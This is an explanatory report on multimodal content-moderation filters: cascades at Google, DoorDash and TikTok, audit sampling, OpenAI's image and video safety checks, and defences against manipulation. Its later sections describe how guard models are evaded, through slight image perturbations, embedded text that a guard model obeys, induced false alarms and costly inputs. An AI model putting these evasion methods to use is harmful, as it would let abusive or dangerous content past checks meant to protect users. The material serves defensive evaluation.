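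Google's later work made the system less dependent on known examples. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to help write descriptions of violations, then searched for images that matched the text. Reviewers could therefore start looking for a new violation by describing it, without an example image. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) retrieved relevant past examples and gave them to a large model along with the new ad. With this method, Google could enforce a rule against a new pattern within days.

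Google now uses models built on Gemini to assess the likely intent behind an ad before it runs. According to PPC Land, a trade publication reporting on Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report, these models analyse hundreds of billions of signals, including account age, advertiser behaviour and campaign structure. Such signals could catch a dishonest advertiser even when the ad's picture looks innocent. The number of signals doesn't show how many ads a large model processes in full. Recall can't be calculated from PPC Land's headline figure of 8.3 billion blocked ads without also knowing how many bad ads got through.

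When reviewing ads, Google also has more time than a chat service, which has to judge each message as it arrives. Google reviews most ads within one business day, according to its help page *How automation is used in content moderation*, so it can collect similar ads and check them together.

### DoorDash's chat and image checks

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, checks messages between customers and couriers before delivering them. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the company's cascade developed. At first, a free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest, leaving only 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise model, which scored them from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

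After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million results, which it used to train its own small classifier. This classifier replaced the first two stages and now handles 99.8% of messages. Most messages get a verdict in under 300 milliseconds, while those that go on to the precise model can take up to three seconds. Starting with existing services and training a classifier on their results is practical for a company with no labelled data. But if the old stages cleared harmful messages, the new classifier may learn to clear similar ones.

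In a talk of the same name, published in August 2026, Pereira said that the volume was more than 4 million messages a day and that fewer than 10% reached the large model. The earlier figure of 0.2% is consistent with this, but the budget depends on the actual share. At 4 million messages a day, the large model would check 8,000 messages if the share were 0.2% and 400,000 if it were 10%.

DoorDash also checks more than 200,000 images a day, using a commercial image-recognition service instead of a large multimodal model. It first tested a different service on every image for two weeks without acting on the results. Staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones, and found too many false alarms. The service DoorDash chose instead scores many kinds of content separately, so the company could set a different threshold for each. It adds about half a second per image. This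 service is probably enough for explicit pictures, but images and text go through separate pipelines, so a threat like the knife post could pass both.

DoorDash reports a 50% fall in low- and medium-severity incidents since launch. This figure compares incidents before and after the whole system was introduced, including options such as cancelling an order after an abusive message, so it doesn't measure the filters' accuracy. The fall suggests that a cascade can be useful even if its first stage misses some abuse.

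### How these shortcuts fail

DoorDash's router cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations. The large model might have interpreted them correctly but, as Pereira explains, it never received them, so improving that model would not have helped. DoorDash learned of the problem when complaints reached its safety staff, then collected examples and retrained the router, which is now in its ninth version.

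Similarity searches have the same weakness with new kinds of harm. TikTok's router looks for videos similar to its seeds, and Google's 2024 system started each round from known violations. Each round can find more violations like these but miss other kinds. Someone trying to evade the router can exploit this gap.

Quick updates shorten the time during which new kinds of harmful content get through. Liang and colleagues say TikTok can respond to a new trend within one day by adding seeds, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average. At ByteDance, Yang and colleagues trained a small detector for dangerous behaviour in schools from fewer than 50 examples. It caught 86.7% of the relevant videos with the captioning model's output and 56.7% without it. In both cases, someone had to notice the trend first.

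Grouping fails when two items look alike but need different verdicts. If a platform groups posts by image alone, the post that pairs the knife photograph with the message to Anna falls into the same group as a recipe that uses the same photograph. A "safe" verdict on the recipe would then also clear the threat. Qiao and colleagues found that grouping worked better when similarity was measured using both images and text. A stricter similarity threshold also helps, but it creates more groups and so more checks.

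Grouping concentrates errors, even when every image in a group deserves the same verdict. Suppose 100,000 images form 1,000 groups of 100, and the large model judges 2% of images wrongly. On average, 2,000 images get the wrong verdict with or without grouping, but with grouping they make up about 20 whole groups instead of being scattered. One advertiser could then lose an entire campaign, or 100 copies of a harmful picture could stay up.

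Meta wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and its software then automatically removed matching posts. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned one of these removals and warned that such banks can amplify a single mistake. By then, 215 users had appealed and 98% of the appeals had succeeded. Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, as Popular Science reported in *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*.

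People made the original error, but copying would spread a model's mistake in the same way. Each successful appeal restored one post without correcting the entry that had caused the removal. A platform that copies verdicts should therefore record where each one came from, and recheck the original when a copy turns out to be wrong. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a tool that uses appeals to find the causes of such false positives.

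### Auditing what the router discards

An operator can measure how much harmful content a router misses by having people, or a more accurate model, label a random sample of the items it discards. The sample has to be random because one drawn from complaints would include only harm that someone chose to report, and one drawn with another similarity search would tend to miss the same things as the first search.

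Suppose a router receives 100 million posts a day, passes on 2.5 million and discards 97.5 million. Reviewers label 10,000 random discarded posts and find 20 harmful ones, or 0.2%. That implies about 195,000 harmful posts a day among the discards, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120,000 to 300,000. Suppose a similar sample of the posts passed on shows that 800,000 of them are harmful. Then:

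router's recall = harmful passed on / (harmful passed on + harmful discarded) = 800,000 / 995,000 = 80%

The interval for recall is about 73 to 87%, which is narrow enough to show that the router misses many violations. Even if the sample contained no harmful posts, up to about 0.03% of the discards, or 29,000 posts a day, could still be harmful at 95% confidence.

For rare harms, a simple random sample contains too few violations to be useful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest addresses this. Each day, the company samples from everything users saw, favoring posts with more views or higher risk scores. Every post has some chance of being chosen, including those that its safety models rate as harmless. Analysts then correct for the uneven odds, so a post that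 was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much.

With the same labelling budget, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations in its samples when it used risk scores. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate gets less precise but stays unbiased. Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating posts, so its audit measures the combined losses from all its filter stages. An operator that also records which stage cleared each post could work out how much of the loss comes from the router.

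Pinterest uses a multimodal model to label 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy, and people check some of the labels. Dobi and colleagues give typical lengths of 3,000 tokens for the policy, 400 for an image and at most 100 for the answer. At these lengths, labelling 100,000 single-image posts with gpt-6-astra would cost about $3,900 before caching or batch discounts. That is less than 0.4% of the cost of running it on all 100 million images in the earlier example.

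The labelling model's own false alarms can distort the result, because violations are so rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 randomly sampled posts are harmful, and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It adds about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of the violations it reports are not real. If the operator knows the labelling model's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

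If the labelling model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a measured share of violating posts of 0.19% implies a true share of 0.10%. If the false-positive rate were 0.05%, the true share would be 0.16%, so a small error in that rate changes the estimate a lot. Having people check every flagged post in the audit is safer. In this example, checking the roughly 190 flagged posts would cost about $124 at the 65 cents per review in Levi and colleagues' study. Reviewers would also need to check some unflagged posts to estimate how many violations the model misses. The violations they confirm can then serve as new seeds or training examples for the router.

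## How do image and video generators use such a filter?

OpenAI's image generator checks the user's request, then everything that enters the image model, and finally the finished picture. When OpenAI tested this system in 2026 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, about 1% of the prompts resulted in a harmful picture reaching the user. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often the system wrongly blocks harmless pictures, how long a check takes, or what it costs.

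### One request, three checks

A system card is an AI company's description of a model's risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, lists the checks in order. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of Anna and types "Show her being led out of the bank in handcuffs."

First, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before anything reaches the image model. In Images 2.0, this check covered only text. A text check can stop a plainly forbidden request, but this sentence could describe a film scene, and nothing in it shows that "her" refers to a real person.

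Next, a multimodal reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, inspects all the text and images about to enter the image generator. It can connect the handcuffs with the photograph and recognise a request for an image of a fake arrest. It may also receive text the user didn't type, because in thinking mode, which arrived with Images 2.0, ChatGPT can search the web and expand a short prompt before it generates the picture.

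The monitor then inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. Only this check can catch content the prompt didn't ask for, such as blood or a famous person's face.

The generator can also write harmful information into a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert reviewed images, such as infographics, that testers had tried to make dangerous. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, and the monitor applies it to every input and output. An output filter for a modern generator therefore has to interpret the text in an image as well as its visual content.

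Each later check has more information to use, but blocking a request there also wastes more. A request blocked at the first check costs OpenAI only the processing of one text, while one blocked at the last check costs it the generation of the whole image and leaves the user with nothing after the wait.

None of the three checks can detect how people later use the picture. A realistic image of a flooded street might illustrate a lesson or a false news report. OpenAI therefore also adds origin metadata and an invisible watermark to its pictures so that other people can identify them later. To find biological misuse, it also has reasoning models and human reviewers search past conversations for patterns that no single request would reveal, and it suspends some of the accounts they find.

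### How the design changed

The design goes back to the image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) described three barriers in an addendum to that model's system card. The chat model could refuse a request, a filter could block the prompt, and another filter could block the finished picture. The new generator was part of ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's older one, DALL·E, was a separate model. It could also transform pictures that users uploaded, so the filters had to handle photographs of real people as well as written prompts.

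OpenAI loosened its rules at the same time. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by its head of model behaviour, explains the move from refusing whole sensitive subjects to blocking what would cause real-world harm. This makes filtering harder, because a filter that blocks only harmful pictures of politicians has to judge what each picture conveys, whereas it could enforce a ban on all of them mostly by recognising faces.

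OpenAI extended the same approach to video and audio with Sora 2, launched in September 2025. By Images 2.0, in April 2026, the monitor was checking inputs as well as outputs, after a first stage of text classifiers. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the first stage as a language model that checks requests against policy. It also lists a combined analysis of uploaded images and prompts to catch malicious edits. Both changes shift more of the filtering to models that can weigh context.

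Images 2.6 followed in November 2026, with its own system card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), it generates images 50% faster than before, and people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. Faster generation makes a filter's delay more noticeable. The 1.59-second check from the latency example would add 8% to a 20-second generation, but about a quarter to a six-second one, which is possible on the fastest setting.

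### How often the image filters fail

OpenAI reported how often the 4o image generator kept harmful output from users and how often it let harmless output through. In one test, the filters alone scored 95.5% on the first measure and 94.1% on the second. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the scores were 97.1% and 85.6%. The refusals removed about a third of the remaining failures on harmful content, but they raised the share of harmless requests wrongly stopped from 5.9% to 14.4%. An operator with a good output filter might reasonably let the chat model refuse less.

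To test the checks in Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts and let the generator make a picture each time. A grading model then decided, by consensus of ten judgements, which pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of those each check would have stopped. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
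|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the picture check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The two checks make fairly different mistakes. In instant mode, the picture check missed 12.7% of the 685 violations and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If these misses were unrelated, about 20 violations would get past both checks, which is not far from the actual 27. The prompt check would also have stopped 529 violations before the generator did any work, so it saves computing power even when the picture check would have caught the same violation.

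Recall was 87.5% in thinking mode and 96.1% in instant mode. Even so, about 0.8% of all generations in thinking mode ended in a harmful picture that neither check caught, compared with 0.9% in instant mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so fewer violations reached the filter, and those that did were probably harder to recognise. A filter's recall therefore depends on the generator it is paired with, and the same filter can have lower recall when the generator produces fewer harmful pictures.

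These figures also depend on the grader. If the grader misses some of the same harmful pictures as the monitor, the filter's recall will look higher than it is.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported what happened to each adversarial prompt. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in that release.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
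| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

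Sexual prompts rarely led to a safe picture, so protection depended on the filter, which let through about one in 170 of the rest. Most wrongdoing prompts led to a safe picture, but more than a fifth of those that didn't ended with a harmful picture on the screen. Wrongdoing may be harder to judge than nudity, which is visible in the image itself, because it may depend on what the image explains or how someone could use it.

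Some of these groups are very small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and even with no failures in 39 prompts, the true failure rate could be about 7%. The other model, Flare, showed harmful pictures for 1.41% of all prompts and Images 2.0 for 1.64%, but none of the differences in this column is statistically significant. Images 2.0 did almost twice as badly here as in its own card, so results from different cards are not comparable.

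Neither of these 2026 cards reports a false-positive rate, so a teacher who wants a picture of a battlefield can't learn from them how often the system will refuse. In the Images 2.0 test, the grader judged 2,427 pictures to be safe, but OpenAI does not say how many of them the filters would have blocked. The "blocked" column for Images 2.5 doesn't give the rate either, because it includes every adversarial prompt that the system stopped, even if the picture would have been harmless. Images 2.5 blocked slightly fewer prompts than its predecessor and showed no more harmful pictures, so there is no sign that it simply became stricter.

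### What video adds

A video can break the rules in one frame, in one spoken sentence, or through the combination of the two. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that scanned the prompt, frames from the finished video, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. A multimodal reasoning model then decided whether to block the video.

Such a filter misses events that fall between frames. It also loses the speaker's voice and any sound that isn't speech, because a transcript keeps only the words. If a clip shows a man sharpening a knife while a voice says "Saving this one for you, Anna", the filter has to combine a frame with a line of transcript, just as it had to combine the picture and caption in the original post. OpenAI's card doesn't say how many frames the filters sampled, or whether one model always judged pictures and speech together.

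The Sora 2 card reports both kinds of error, unlike the newer image cards. OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a version of the video model it had trained to comply with every request, so the results measure the filters separately from the generator's own refusals.

| Policy area | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
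| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm filter caught the most and also raised the most false alarms, which is consistent with a low threshold for blocking. The harmless videos apparently came from the same adversarial prompts, so many of them probably resembled violations. If so, ordinary users would see fewer wrongful blocks than these rates suggest.

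False alarms waste more generation time for video because a clip takes longer to make than a picture. Suppose a generator takes 10 seconds to make a picture and two minutes to make a clip, and the output check wrongly blocks 3% of harmless results. For every 1,000 harmless requests, the operator discards five minutes of work on pictures or an hour of work on clips. Checking the prompt is therefore more valuable for video, even if it catches only the obvious cases.

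Stopping a bad video halfway would also save computing power. OpenAI has said that its monitor evaluates Sora 2's output "step-wise" and in real time, which could mean that it stops videos this way. But according to the system card, the output check happens after the video is complete.

OpenAI also varied the thresholds by audience. Sora 2 applied stricter ones to users who might be under 18, to generations based on an uploaded image that seemed to show a minor, and to anything in the app's public feed. An adult could therefore be allowed to make a video that was not acceptable for the feed.

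### A filter that reads the policy each time

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company uses its Safety Reasoner model to check the output of its image generators and Sora 2. Like many guard models, Safety Reasoner reads the written policy along with each item. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched that of human experts.

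OpenAI can therefore change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier, which is most useful when a generator is new and nobody yet knows how people will misuse it. OpenAI says it often launches with strict policies and a lot of computing power for checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. People who try a new generator in its first weeks will probably get more refusals than later users.

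OpenAI limits the time and cost of this reasoning in two ways. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, high-recall classifiers like those in its Moderation API first select the content for Safety Reasoner to review. In other cases, Safety Reasoner runs after the user receives the reply. Running it afterward keeps the service fast and still lets OpenAI intervene, but would work poorly for pictures, which a user can save within seconds. OpenAI's image generator holds the picture until the monitor has checked it.

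Even with these savings, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, as mentioned earlier, or about 19 units for every 100 used for everything else. OpenAI doesn't say which launches these were, so the figure may not apply to an image generator. It also dates from 2025 and describes the most compute-intensive cases, so it is better evidence of how much compute OpenAI was willing to use than of how much a filter normally needs.

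Outside developers can use a related pair of models, gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI released the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. For example, a game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating. These models accept only text, so the operator of an image generator could use them to check prompts but would need another model to check the images.

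OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with Safety Reasoner and three general-purpose models. In the first test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the model applied all of them correctly. The other two columns give F1 scores on public text datasets.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
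|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The 52.2% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all five right only 53% of the time. Training for the task helped much more than model size did. It added 11 to 14 points in the first test, while the larger safeguard model beat the smaller one by less than three points there and did not beat it on the public sets.

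OpenAI warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the developer's policy. This is another reason for reviewers not to accept that reasoning without checking it.

OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. This seems to conflict with its advice to use reasoning for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly. The better choice probably depends on how many labelled examples a developer has.

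Consistent with this, OpenAI used dedicated classifiers for child sexual abuse material alongside the reasoning monitor in Sora 2. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of an image classifier trained only to detect such material. The rule against this material hardly ever changes, so being able to edit the policy is of little use, and a missed image does exceptional harm.

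### The missing figures

OpenAI has documented its safeguards in more detail than the developers of some other generators have. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* covers the filter for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. The filter is a small image model, based on an older system called CLIP, that identifies sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. It checks only the finished picture and uses neither the request nor a written policy. Much of the card consists of the placeholder "More information needed", even where the developer's name should be, so it gives an operator little basis for a comparison. People who run the generator on their own computers can choose whether to use the filter, a choice OpenAI's users don't have.

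OpenAI's cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 leave out most of what an operator would need to plan a similar system, including how long each check takes, what it costs, and what share of ordinary requests each stage stops. The published speeds cover only generation, but users also wait for the checks before and after it. For instance, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says the new version cut generation latency by up to 50%.

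At four billion images a week, or about 571 million a day, checking every finished picture once with a 300-token analysis would cost roughly $144,000 a day, or 0.025 cents per picture. This estimate uses the token counts and gpt-6-luna prices from the earlier cost example. OpenAI's real cost could be well above or below it, since the company runs its own models, also checks the inputs and may generate longer analyses. But at anything near that price, the check would be a small expense for each picture, and the added time would matter more to the person waiting.

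## Can the filter itself be manipulated, and what does defence cost?

People can manipulate multimodal filters, and small changes to a picture may be enough. In Meta's own test of a 2024 guard model, such changes raised the share of harmful prompts judged safe from 21% to 70%. Defences help, and the faster ones add less than 0.3 seconds, but they lose much of their effect once people adapt their content to evade them.

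### Four kinds of failure

A change that a person would hardly notice can push a harmful picture's score below the filter's threshold. The filter learns the boundary between safe and unsafe from ordinary pictures, and its score can be badly wrong on slightly altered versions that never appeared in training. Chi and colleagues point out that images are easier to manipulate in this way than text, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts while text can only change a whole token at a time. Cruder disguises, such as warped lettering, instead make the content hard for the vision encoder to recognise.

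**Harmless content is flagged.** The same sensitivity can push a harmless picture's score above the threshold. Chi and colleagues (2024) mentioned this possibility but wrote that it "does not seem to be a useful goal". *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that safe images can be manipulated so that four multimodal guard models flag them as unsafe, with a success rate of up to 84%. If an operator responded to the false alarms by raising its threshold, more harmful content would get through.

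**A guard model can obey text inside the content it is judging.** The model receives the policy and the post as one sequence of tokens and relies on learned patterns to tell them apart. Words in a caption, on a sign in the picture or in a transcript can therefore influence the verdict as if the operator had written them. A conventional classifier doesn't have this weakness because it follows no instructions. If the filter can only return a verdict, the worst outcome is a wrong verdict, but a filter that also writes an analysis could mislead the reviewer who relies on it.

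**Checks become slow or expensive.** The work per item depends on the size of the image, the length of the video and, in reasoning mode, how much the model writes. Suppose a filter normally writes 300 tokens per item, but 10% of items make it write 3,000. At the 5 ms per token in the earlier latency example, each of those items takes about 15 seconds, while other users' posts wait in the queue. The filter's total output nearly doubles.

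### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

When Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision in November 2024, Chi and colleagues published a test of how well it withstood deliberate manipulation. They used 100 harmful conversations that included an image and 100 that were text only. The table shows how often the model judged harmful content safe, before and after the researchers altered part of the conversation.

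| What the filter judged | What the researchers altered | Judged safe before | Judged safe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an image | Image, slightly | 21% | 70% |
| Prompt with an image | Image, without limit | 21% | 82% |
| Reply to a prompt with an image | Image, slightly | 6% | 22% |
| Reply to a prompt with an image | Image, without limit | 6% | 27% |
| Text-only prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
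| Reply to a text-only prompt | Prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Reply to a text-only prompt | Reply | 16% | 75% |

Changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range produced most of the effect. Removing that limit added only 12 points on prompts and 5 on replies.

The reply check was harder to manipulate because the model's verdict depended mainly on the reply, which the user doesn't write. Altering the reply was as effective as altering a prompt, but in practice an attacker would first have to control what the chatbot writes. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the prompt and the reply. Since both image tests used the same 100 conversations, no more than 22% could have passed both checks after slight changes.

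A social platform doesn't have this second line of defence. The uploader supplies both the picture and the caption, and so controls everything the filter judges. The results for prompts are therefore a better guide to a platform's risk than those for replies.

These are worst-case figures. The researchers had full access to the model, which anyone can download, and chose each change specifically to mislead it. They also knew how the chatbot would reply, which a real user might not. With 100 conversations per test, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

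### What later tests add

Most later results are not comparable with Meta's, because the researchers altered the content for other purposes. *IVT-Guard* (2026) describes a multimodal model that detects AI-generated images, video and text rather than harmful content. The model lost less than three percentage points of accuracy under a range of common alterations, but unlike those Chi and colleagues used, these were not chosen to mislead the specific model being tested.

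Even innocent edits can affect a safety decision. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests multimodal models on images altered in ways that preserve their meaning, such as mild rotation, cropping and resizing, and warns that such changes often destabilise the boundary between what a model answers and refuses. A platform that resizes every upload should therefore measure its filter's accuracy on the resized images.

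In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a small multimodal detector on images altered to make a chatbot misbehave. It ranked a random harmful input above a random harmless one 96 to 99.9% of the time, depending on the strength of the alteration. An older detector, JailDAM, did so 79 to 89% of the time. SelfGuard performed well, but the alterations targeted the chatbot, not the detector, so the results don't show that newer filters have overcome the weakness that Meta measured.

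### Disguised text on a social platform

Much of the disguised material on social platforms is spam, such as contact details hidden in an ordinary-looking picture to lure users elsewhere. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter multimodal model that Hello Group, a Chinese social-media company, trained to find such material. The researchers built 2,504 test images that imitate the disguises people use and measured the share of forbidden characters each model recognised.

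| Kind of image | Images | InternVL 3.5 2B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Xuanwu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy watermarks | 384 | 61.4% | 63.8% | 93.1% |
| Small text | 380 | 77.3% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Handwriting | 791 | 80.2% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
| Warped text | 243 | 59.0% | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Long images | 60 | 57.3% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| Visual noise | 357 | 55.1% | 73.3% | 79.1% |
| Combined layouts | 98 | 58.1% | 74.3% | 74.6% |
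| Text fused into AI-generated images | 191 | 14.3% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 2,504 | 64.8% | 76.7% | 82.8% |

Xuanwu's overall lead over Gemini, a much larger general-purpose model, comes mostly from its results on watermarks. The two are about level on small text, handwriting and long images. Gemini had no special training for this task, and newer general-purpose models may do better. Xuanwu's results also depend partly on Gemini, which Hello Group used to help label some of Xuanwu's training data.

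The percentages measure how much of the text a model can recognise, not how many posts it would block. A filter may identify spam from half a telephone number, or recognise every character and still misjudge the post. But a model that recognises a third of the text in AI-generated images will probably miss many of the posts that use them to break the rules, however good its policy is.

Training on altered examples improved Xuanwu's scores, but the model remained weak on AI-generated images. After general training, it recognised 63.8% of the hidden text. A stage that included 257,000 spam examples raised this to 75.4%, and the final stages, which included another 849,000, raised it to 82.8%. Over the same stages, its score on watermarks rose from 64% to 93%, while its score on AI-generated images rose only from 23% to 33%.

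Recognising small text also takes more computing power. Xuanwu splits a large image into as many as 12 tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole image, each using 256 tokens. The image can therefore take up to 3,328 tokens, compared with 256 in the earlier cost example, which would raise the complete check from 1,000 input tokens to about 4,070. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that even with the tiles, the model can miss tiny text under several overlapping watermarks, where only a few pixels of each character remain.

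### What each defence costs

**Training on altered examples** mainly reduces the harmful content that gets through, and can also reduce false alarms if the examples include altered harmless content. It does not slow down checks. Training Xuanwu took about 3,500 processor-hours in total, or roughly $10,500 at the illustrative price of $3 per hour used earlier. That excludes the much harder work of collecting examples. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that hardened models produced less toxic output than ordinary ones at every strength of image alteration tested. However, this training prepares a model best for the alterations its developers thought of.

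**Cleaning the input** means trying to remove an alteration before the image reaches the filter. *SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) lists several ways to do this, including smoothing out fine noise, masking irrelevant parts of the picture and converting the image to text. All of them discard information. Smoothing that removes a subtle alteration may also erase small print, so it suits a filter for violent photographs better than one for hidden contact details. An operator could check both the original and the cleaned copy and flag the post if either looks harmful, but this roughly doubles the computation and can raise more false alarms.

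**A separate detector** looks for signs of manipulation instead of judging the content against the whole policy. SelfGuard, one such detector, was trained mostly on 239 harmless image-text pairs and altered versions of them, such as ones whose caption no longer matched the picture. It needs no collection of real manipulated posts, which helps when a new kind of manipulation appears. Detection takes 0.058 seconds per item on a consumer graphics card. The full pipeline, in which the detector's result determines what warning a chatbot receives, takes 0.832 seconds.

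The detector takes only 0.058 seconds per check, but 100 million checks a day would still take about 1,600 processor-hours, or $4,800 at $3 per hour. That is more than the $4,200 for the main check in the earlier example, although batching and cheaper hardware would reduce the detector's cost.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. In a test by Jing and colleagues that included harmless but unusual requests, such as very long questions, SelfGuard caught 99.1% of the harmful inputs but also flagged 20.2% of the harmless ones. The other detectors flagged between 27 and 40%. But the full pipeline made no wrongful refusals on a standard set of harmless questions with one of the chatbots. An operator that tested only on standard questions would therefore underestimate how often the detector flags harmless but unusual requests.

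Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, use a detector more selectively. Their defence leaves inputs alone if the detector scores them low, refuses those it scores high and adds examples of safe behaviour to the rest. On the model Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the share of manipulated image inputs that led to harmful answers from 57.7% to 25.6%. Adding the examples to every input cut it only to 38.1% and lowered the model's scores on ordinary tasks more.

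This defence added 9 to 18% to the response time across five models, with lower percentages on larger models. The researchers attribute this to a detector that takes about the same time regardless of the model it protects. But the added time grew from 0.13 seconds on the smallest model to 0.27 on the largest, so the detector can't be the whole explanation. The larger model probably also took longer to process the added examples.

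**A second model of a different kind** can catch what the first one misses, because an alteration tuned to one model may not work on another. For this reason, Chi and colleagues recommend a text-only check alongside the image check. Altered pixels can't affect a text-only model, but it would miss the knife post.

In SHIELD, the second model is a general-purpose one that sorts inputs into 45 categories and attaches instructions for the chatbot to refuse, redirect or answer. The classification took 1.23 or 2.65 seconds, depending on the model, and cost a few cents per 1,000 inputs. With SHIELD, the share of harmful answers fell by 19 percentage points on one chatbot and about 12 on another, hardly changed on two more, and rose by 6 on the fifth.

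*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also has the second model review the chatbot's answer. This took about 1.5 seconds, roughly as long as the 300-token analysis in the latency example. With both steps, harmful answers fell by 15 and 8 points on two chatbots, stayed level on a third, and rose from 6 to 23% on a fourth, Llama 3.2 Vision. Without the defence, Llama gave irrelevant or meaningless responses to 73% of the harmful requests. The added guidance reduced these to 39%, but it also led the model to follow some of the harmful requests. An operator therefore can't assume that a defence developed for one model will protect another.

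*Agentic Moderation* reports 0.015 seconds for the first screening step, but SHIELD's classification took at least 1.23 seconds. The shorter time probably leaves out the call to the classifying model, so it is not a reliable estimate of the delay an operator would see.

The table compares the defences with published measurements. The gains come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences.

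| Defence | Measured change | Added latency | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on altered examples (Xuanwu) | Hidden text recognised: 63.8% to 82.8% | None | 0.08% on the disguised-text test |
| Separate detector (SelfGuard) | 99.1% of harmful inputs caught | 0.058 s; full pipeline 0.832 s | 20.2% of harmless but unusual inputs |
| Detector with added safe examples | Harmful answers: 57.7% to 25.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.13–0.27 s (9–18%) | 2.4% for the detector alone |
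| Second model as classifier (SHIELD) | Harmful answers: down 19 points to up 6 | 1.23–2.65 s | Not reported |
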